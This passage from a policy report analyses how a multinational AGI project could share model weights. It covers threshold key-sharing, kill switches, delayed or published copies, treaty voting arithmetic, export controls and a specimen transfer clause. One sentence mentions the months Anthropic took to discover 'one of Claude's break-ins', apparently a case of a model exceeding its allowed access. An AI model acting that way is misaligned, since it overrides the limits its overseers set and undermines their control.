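4. Any other pair gets the same answer. The first and third members see a rise of 6 in two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third see a rise of 3 in one step and go back two steps from (2, 13), which gives 13 − 6 = 7.

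One member alone cannot work out the secret, because many lines pass through a single point. The line through (1, 10) could have a slope of 3 and a secret of 7, a slope of 5 and a secret of 5, or a slope of 1 and a secret of 9. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the secret. To require six holders instead of two, the project replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

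The project can encrypt the weights once, store the encrypted file in several places and split the encryption key into shares. Splitting the file itself would be impractical because each share is as big as the secret being split. Nine shares of a one-terabyte file would take up nine terabytes, and every update would need nine more. A typical key is only 32 bytes long.

### Forethought's nine founders

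A note by Forethought applies this idea to a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give parts to each founder, and two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The aim is to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI. Forethought describes the note as work in progress, and the draft treaty in it does not include the scheme.

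If decryption requires six of the nine founders, any four can block it by refusing. The United States could not open the weights alone, nor could it stop the others from opening them, because 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude it. The allies would value this, but it could be very hard to get through the US Congress. The United States could ask that every group include it, but that would restore the veto that the scheme was meant to remove.

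Threshold sharing protects the group from a rogue host much better than it protects a single member in a dispute with the host, because that member would need five others to take its side. If each of the other eight had an independent 50% chance of agreeing, the member would get the five it needs about 36% of the time. Their decisions would not actually be independent, since several of them depend on the United States for their defence.

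Threshold sharing also protects the weights only while they stay encrypted. A machine ordinarily has to hold usable weights in its memory to answer requests. Soldiers who took over a data centre during normal operation would not need anyone's share of the key unless the hardware hid the weights from them. Cryptographers can compute with data that stays split or encrypted, but their methods are far too slow for everyday use of a large model. Threshold sharing therefore suits backups, unreleased models and files in escrow better than a running service.

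A single decryption can create a permanent full copy. If six founders agree to decrypt the weights for one emergency, whoever runs the machine can save them. The founders could limit this risk by combining their shares only inside trusted hardware. They would also have to trust that nobody had kept an unencrypted copy from the training run.

### Kill switches

Forethought would also give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches for the project's data centres. This covers part of the gap left by threshold sharing. If the United States seized a running data centre, another founder could shut it down. The shutdown would clear the weights from the machines' working memory, leaving the United States with an encrypted file that only six founders together could open.

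But any holder could also stop the service for everyone, whether by mistake, out of spite or because a hacker controlled its switch. If each of nine holders had an independent 1% chance a year of doing so wrongly, the annual chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 9%. Requiring two holders to act together would cut that to about 0.3%, and seems a better design because a real seizure by the host would probably alarm more than one government.

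A switch that any one government can use would also bring back the hold-up problem, because a member could threaten to turn off a model that its partners' hospitals and tax offices depended on. Governments that want protection from one foreign off-switch may not be reassured by a system in which nine foreign governments can each turn the model off.

The host could also cut the wire to the switch. Belfield describes a feature, remote enforcement, that would keep this from working. The chip needs regular signed approval from another party, and it slows down or stops if the approval doesn't arrive. Cutting the wire would stop the machines, but so would an ordinary network failure that lasted too long. Belfield proposes the feature as a way to deter chip smuggling and expects it to need more research.

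No kill switch can reach weights that somebody has already copied to a machine outside the project.

### Delayed copies of older models

A project could also give its members usable copies of a model, but only after replacing it with a newer one. Each member could then run, study and alter the older model as it liked. The newest model, which a thief or rival would most want, would stay under the project's control.

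The right delay depends on what members could download for free. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. If the project's model matches the best closed models when it is new, a copy that arrived three months later would be one to four months ahead of the open models in cyber abilities, while one that arrived a year later would be five to eight months behind them.

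The gap may be wider elsewhere. A 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which Özcan and colleagues cite, ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Many governments would also prefer an older model whose history they knew. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and some defence ministries would refuse to use them however well they performed.

An old copy provides much less insurance than a new one. At the ageing rates assumed earlier, a member that always received year-old models would have half the cover in the first year after a cut-off and none in the second, which is a third of the total cover a new copy would provide. The delay matters less for routine work.

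The delay also gives the project time to find faults before they spread to machines it doesn't control. Six months might not be enough, since Anthropic took from January to August 2026 to discover one of Claude's break-ins. Dangerous abilities also don't fade with age, so the project should test each model again before releasing it, rather than releasing copies automatically on a set date.

### Publishing the weights to everyone

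Publishing the weights would give a copy to every member and to everyone else, so nobody would need to steal them. No government could cut another off from the model, and members would have no reason to quarrel over who deserved a copy. Independent researchers could look for faults in it.

The economic case for sharing a model is that one country's use of it leaves just as much for the others. Tan and colleagues argue that such models benefit society far more than developers could earn from them, so private companies will supply too few and restrict them too much. They suggest only that regulators could tie some of the funding for a national AI utility to publishing weights or passing independent audits, and do not propose that the joint company publish its main model.

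The project could offer members earlier access, a say in what the model learns and guaranteed capacity on its servers. These benefits could help a finance minister explain why taxpayers should fund a model that other countries get for nothing. They could be worth a lot to a small member, because even free weights need expensive computers to run. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give their weights away and sell the technology around them, so users still come to depend on the companies.

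Publication is also the only option that the project can't reverse at all. With eight national copies, the project at least knows whom to ask to install a correction. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

Özcan and colleagues therefore want developers to base each model's openness on how safe they can show it to be. Most models could remain open to all. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download its weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank screen the people who use their data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to share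 in any of these ways.

A joint project could use similar tiers, publishing its small models and keeping its strongest one on its own servers. Governments seem willing to support this approach in general terms. In July 2026, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The project would still have to decide how much assurance a particular model needs.

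### How the options compare

The table assumes that both the project and the member carry out the arrangement competently. "Continuity" means what the member can still use after the host cuts off access.

| Option | Continuity | Secrecy of the member's work | Added risk of theft | Can the project recall the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed hosted access | Poor, unless other countries have spare capacity | Poor | Low | Yes, at once |
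| National site run by project staff | Fair, while the staff stay | Fair | One more full site | Yes, unless the member seizes it |
| National site on trusted hardware | Good until the key expires | Good | Low if the seal holds | Yes, when the key expires |
| Licensed body | Good, but without updates | Fair, because inspectors watch it | One more full site | Only if the body obeys |
| Escrow | None until release, then good | Poor until release, then good | Low until release, then high | Only before release |
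| Delayed copy | Good for routine work, poor at the frontier | Good | High, but for an older model | No |
| Publication | Good for the published version | Good on the member's own machines | Nothing left to steal | No |
| Full copy, for comparison | Good at first, then fading | Good | One more full site | No |

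## Who should decide on handing over weights, and on what terms?

The founding treaty needs to settle who may approve giving a member a full copy of the weights and what the member must do first, because the project can't take a copy back. It can end hosted access by closing the member's account, or cut off a sealed machine by letting its key expire. No government has signed a treaty of this kind, but Forethought has drafted one, and older agreements and export law supply some of the missing terms.

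### An automatic right, a manager's decision or a vote

An automatic right to the weights would suit a member that fears a hold-up, because the host could not demand concessions in exchange for them. But the founders would be promising to share a model that has not been trained yet. An agreement signed in 2027 could cover a 2031 model with abilities the founders had not imagined, and the government that received it might have been elected after the signing.

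Because a transfer is permanent, delaying it can be worthwhile. On the earlier assumptions, a copy is worth €45 million a year as insurance to a member that values the hosted service at €1 billion a year, so delaying eight such copies by a year costs the members €360 million. Suppose a year of testing might reveal a danger that would do €10 billion of damage once the copies were out. The delay is worth more than it costs if the chance of finding that danger is above 3.6%. These figures are invented. Waiting can also have permanent effects, because a host that cut the others off during that year would be unlikely to vote to send them the weights afterwards.

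The project's managers could decide faster than governments, and they would know the model best. Abecassis and colleagues want appointed leaders to run the project with considerable freedom, under member states' oversight. But giving a foreign ministry a strategic asset is a diplomatic decision, and managers have to obey the government of the country they work in. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that before the June 2026 cut-off, US officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, and sent the order when that failed. A joint project's director would face similar pressure from the host, and perhaps from whichever member paid the most.

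That leaves a reserved decision, one that the member governments keep for themselves. Its weakness is that a government can demand a favour in return for its support at every vote. The project can limit this by having governments vote once on each model instead of once on each member. If they approve a model, every member that meets published conditions gets a copy of the weights. The conditions then have to be strict enough to exclude a member that the others don't trust, because there will be no second vote on individual members.

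Managers should still be able to postpone a delivery, since they will probably be the first to hear of a flaw. A mistaken delay of a few weeks does little harm compared with a mistaken release.

### Counting the votes in Forethought's draft

Forethought would make "when to release the weights of a model" a major decision, requiring two-thirds of the votes. The wording could cover both publishing the weights and giving a member a copy. Votes would follow shares in the project. The United States would have 52% and the other founders 15%, which must be their combined share because the total would otherwise exceed 100%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train frontier models without the project's permission nor attack its members. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

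If all the shares carry votes, the United States has 52%, almost 15 points short of the two-thirds needed to release the weights. Everyone else together has 48%, so they can't release the weights without the United States. The nine founders together have 67%, a third of a point more than they need. If the eight smaller founders have equal shares, each has just under 1.9%, so a single refusal among them would bring the total down to about 65%, and the others would need votes from outside the founding group.

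But companies can buy some of the 23%, and their shares carry no votes. Forethought does not specify whether the two-thirds refers to all shares or only to those with votes. If only voting shares count, every share that a company buys makes the American share of the vote larger:

| Who holds the 23 points for later investors | Points that carry votes | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
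| Countries hold them all | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Companies hold 10 | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies hold 22 | 78 | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| Companies hold all 23 | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |

Once companies hold 22% of the shares, the United States has exactly two-thirds of the votes and can release the weights alone. Unsold shares would have the same effect, so it might have this power on the first day, before any outsider had invested. It could also amend the treaty alone, because amendments are major decisions too. If the 10% for countries in good standing also carried no votes, companies would need to hold only 12%.

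Forethought's summary of the plan closes this gap by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would then need the agreement of five other founders, however many shares companies held. The draft treaty text omits this requirement, possibly by oversight, but a founder's lawyers would want it there.

Under either version, the United States always has more than a third of the votes, so it can block a release. A member that wants a copy as insurance against the United States would need US agreement to get one. The US veto also fits badly with the note's plan for threshold sharing, under which any six founders could decrypt the weights. Six founders without the United States would be able to do this but would have no legal right to.

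A project could avoid the problem with company shares by separating votes from money. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests this for a company that would develop AGI with investors worldwide. All its shares would earn profits, but some would carry one vote each, others ten and others a thousand. In a joint project, each founder could similarly have a fixed number of votes on the weights, regardless of later investments.

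### What the terms would have to cover

Once governments have approved a model, the terms of transfer determine how much the partners can still influence. The partners can check compliance with some of these terms much better than with others.

| Term | Main choices | Can the partners check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Versions covered | One model, that model with its corrections, or all future models | Yes, because the project controls what it sends |
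| Security | The member certifies its own site, or outside inspectors do | Mostly, at the sites the member declares |
| Permitted uses | A list of allowed uses, or a list of banned ones | Hardly at all for secret work |
| Onward transfer | A complete ban, or exceptions for named companies and agencies | Only if the weights turn up somewhere |
| Logging | Records of who opened the weights, or also of what users asked | Only if the member keeps honest records |
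| Corrections | A deadline for installing them, with or without a duty to stop using the old version | Yes, on the servers that inspectors see |
| Exit | Delete the weights, or keep the last version under continuing duties | No |
| Penalties | Suspension, loss of money or expulsion | Yes, but the partners first need evidence of a breach |

The partners can check the most before they deliver the weights, while the member still wants something from them. A good clause would therefore make as many promises as possible conditions of delivery. For example, if a security certificate lasts one year and the project sends updates only to certified sites, a member that lets its physical or software security lapse would lose its next update. The governments could require a different security level on RAND's scale for each model. Inspectors should come from outside the member's government so that it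 doesn't certify itself.

To define which model versions need a vote, drafters could borrow from a US export rule of January 2025. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. A joint project could similarly transfer a model's weights automatically once open-weight models had overtaken it, and hold votes only on models that were still ahead. The project would need to agree in advance on the tests for comparing models. These should measure dangerous abilities separately, because a model might fall behind in general knowledge and still be the best at finding software flaws.

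A list of allowed uses is safer than a list of banned ones, because a use that nobody foresaw stays forbidden until the governments approve it. Members would also find a list of allowed uses more irritating for that reason. The clause also has to define "weights" broadly enough to include fine-tuned versions, add-ons and distilled models.

Members will probably agree to log who opened the weights and when, but not what their intelligence analysts asked the model. Because each member would keep its own access logs, the logs could help an honest government catch a dishonest employee, but they would be much less useful to partners if the government itself were cheating.

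A deadline for installing corrections is weak on its own, because a member that misses it can keep using the faulty model. A better rule would require the member to install the correction or stop using the model until it does. The rule should also let the member appeal a correction to independent experts.

### Leaving the project and breaking the rules

Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a member could leave only if the founders had meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied it. The members would have to argue about this when they were least likely to agree.

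The project could require a departing member to delete the weights, but it would be impossible to verify that the member had done so. The project could instead let the member keep the last version, subject to continued inspections and the same bans on misuse and transfer. The partners would then have some knowledge of what happened to the copy. However, this would reward leaving, and a government that had just quarrelled with its partners might soon refuse to admit the inspectors. Deletion is probably the better default for a strong new model. In either case, the member's duties should outlast its membership, as Urenco's rules on secrecy and weapons do, so that using or selling a hidden copy would still be a breach.

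A penalty deters misuse only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery is greater than the gain. If secret misuse is worth €150 million to a member and the partners have a 10% chance of discovering it, the penalty must exceed €1.5 billion. On the earlier assumptions, losing the hosted service for two years would cost the member €2 billion, which would be enough. But a member with a new copy can replace €900 million of that, so it would lose only €1.1 billion, too little to deter the misuse. Giving a member a copy therefore weakens the main penalty for misusing it. A forfeitable deposit of more than €400 million could make up the difference if it were held outside the member's territory.

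Somebody must also decide whether a breach has happened. Forethought makes enforcement a major decision, so the United States could block any action against itself. If the accused member could not vote, the others would need 32 of the remaining 48 points to act against the United States, and the eight smaller founders have only 15. An independent panel would be quicker and less political. It would need the power to suspend deliveries while it investigated, but only for a short time, because otherwise an unproven accusation would be an easy way to cut a member off.

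The host is the hardest member to punish because it has the machines. Bostrom points out that if the United States broke such a bargain, other governments could, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own territory. This works only if the project has put valuable machines in those countries.

### When export law overrides the promise

A host that has promised its partners the weights may still have a law that forbids sending them. Under international law, that is no excuse for breaking the promise, but the official who handles the export licence will apply the national law, and a ruling against the host could take years. Congress can also override an earlier treaty within the United States by passing a later law.

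The United States first placed export controls on model weights in January 2025, in the *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model that uses a trillion weights on every token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. If it used only a tenth of its weights on each token, it would have been well below the threshold.

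The controls could also have affected a project outside the United States. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS extended them to some weights produced abroad. It also warned American cloud companies to ask any foreign customer they helped to train such a model whether it planned to export the model, and to apply for a licence if so. The warning did not apply to customers based in a short list of close allies. The list included Finland, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but not Luxembourg or Poland, which are also founders of EFAI. A host's export list can therefore divide a project's members into two classes, even if they are equal under their treaty.

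The Commerce Department never enforced these controls. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced it would not apply the rule. The US Congress's auditor, GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. On 19 November 2026 the department formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

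American officials can act without a standing rule on weights, as they did in June 2026 with a letter to one company. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could next publish a control in a holding category, which would apply to every developer whose models crossed a technical threshold. A copy would be easier to restrict than a hosted service, because the department has long treated letting people abroad download software as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

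China proposed a similar distinction on 16 October 2026. Its draft controls would cover putting restricted models on machines overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data. Public consultation closed on 15 November. If China adopted the draft and joined a project, its partners could use a Chinese-hosted model fairly freely but might need a licence for a copy. If the training data included Chinese state secrets, they might never get one. Any government could adopt a similar ban, so a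 project should find out what conditions come with a member's data before training on that data.

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation controls exports, including electronic transfers, of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its common control list did not originally name AI model weights, but any member state may add its own controls for reasons of public security. The regulation mainly concerns exports from the EU, and most transfers between member states need no licence, so EFAI's seven founding countries could share weights with one another much more easily than with Britain or Canada.

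Drafters can reduce these risks but not remove them. The treaty could require the host to issue standing export licences before anyone pays for a training run, and the project could deliver an encrypted file to each member early, while relations are good. The host could still withdraw a licence later, but the file would already be abroad. Drafters should also leave out the space station agreement's exception for transfers that would break a partner's own laws, because it would let a host cancel the right to a copy by changing its law.

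### If the treaty does not mention ownership

If the treaty doesn't say who owns the weights, ownership will depend on who trained the model and where. A project with its own legal personality, such as the European consortium planned for EFAI, would normally own what its staff produced. If the project hired a company, as Forethought proposes, the company would probably keep the rights to its work unless the contract transferred them. Paying for the training would not give a member government a right to the weights in either case.

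Intellectual property law is of little help to the members. Copyright may not protect weights in some countries, because an automatic process produces them and they may have no human author. Even if it did, and the members were joint owners, the rules on licensing would vary by country. In the United States, one co-owner can generally license the copyright to outsiders without asking the others, though it must share the profits. In Britain, all the co-owners have to agree.

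Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets, and propose that any agreement cover those that members develop together. Trade secret law favours whoever already has the weights. In the EU, for instance, the holder of a trade secret is the person or organisation that lawfully controls it. Without an ownership clause, that would usually be the project or its contractor, operating under the host state's law.

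By default, the operator owns the model, the host state has the most power over it, and the other members have no right to a copy. Members that oppose copies should not rely on this, because if the treaty doesn't forbid it, an engineer on loan from a member's ministry might take home a fine-tuned version and argue that the ministry owned it. Forethought would avoid this gap by making the project the owner of every model and treating any transfer of its intellectual property to a company as a major decision.

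### A specimen clause

The following clause is illustrative. It assumes nine members, and every number in it is open to negotiation.

1. The project owns every model that it trains. A member may hold a model's weights only under this clause.
2. The member governments decide separately on each model. Each has one vote, and at least two-thirds must agree. Their decision applies to every member that meets the conditions in paragraph 3.
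3. Before delivery, the project's inspectors must certify that the member's site meets the security level that the governments chose for that model, and the member must pay a deposit. A certificate lasts one year.
4. The project sends corrections to every certified site. A new model needs a new decision.
5. The project's director may postpone a delivery for up to 30 days for reasons of safety. Only the governments may extend the delay.
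6. The member may use the model for its public services and its national defence. It may not use it for mass surveillance or to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
7. The member may not give the weights to anyone else. "Weights" includes any model that the member makes by altering this one or by training on its answers.
8. The member records everyone who opens the weights and shows these records to the inspectors. The inspectors may not read users' requests.
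9. The member installs each correction within 14 days, or within 48 hours in an emergency. If it can't, it stops using the model until it has done so.
10. A member that leaves deletes the weights in front of the inspectors. Paragraphs 6 and 7 continue to bind it.
11. An independent panel decides within 30 days whether a member has broken this clause. Until then, the project may suspend deliveries to that member. If the panel finds a serious breach, the member loses its deposit and its access to the project's models for two years.
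12. Each member issues the export licences that this clause requires before any member pays for training. If a member later withdraws a licence, the others may stop their payments to the project.

Paragraph 2 would be the hardest to negotiate because it would let six governments approve a transfer without the host. Members worried about the host need that provision, but it is the one Washington would be least likely to accept. One compromise would give the host a veto only over models that are still ahead of the best open-weight ones.

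Paragraphs 6, 7 and 10 depend mostly on trust, although the deposit gives a member some reason to keep its word. If a host changes its law, paragraph 12 lets the others stop paying, but it can't prevent the change. Losing their money will worry a host much more before an expensive training run than after one.
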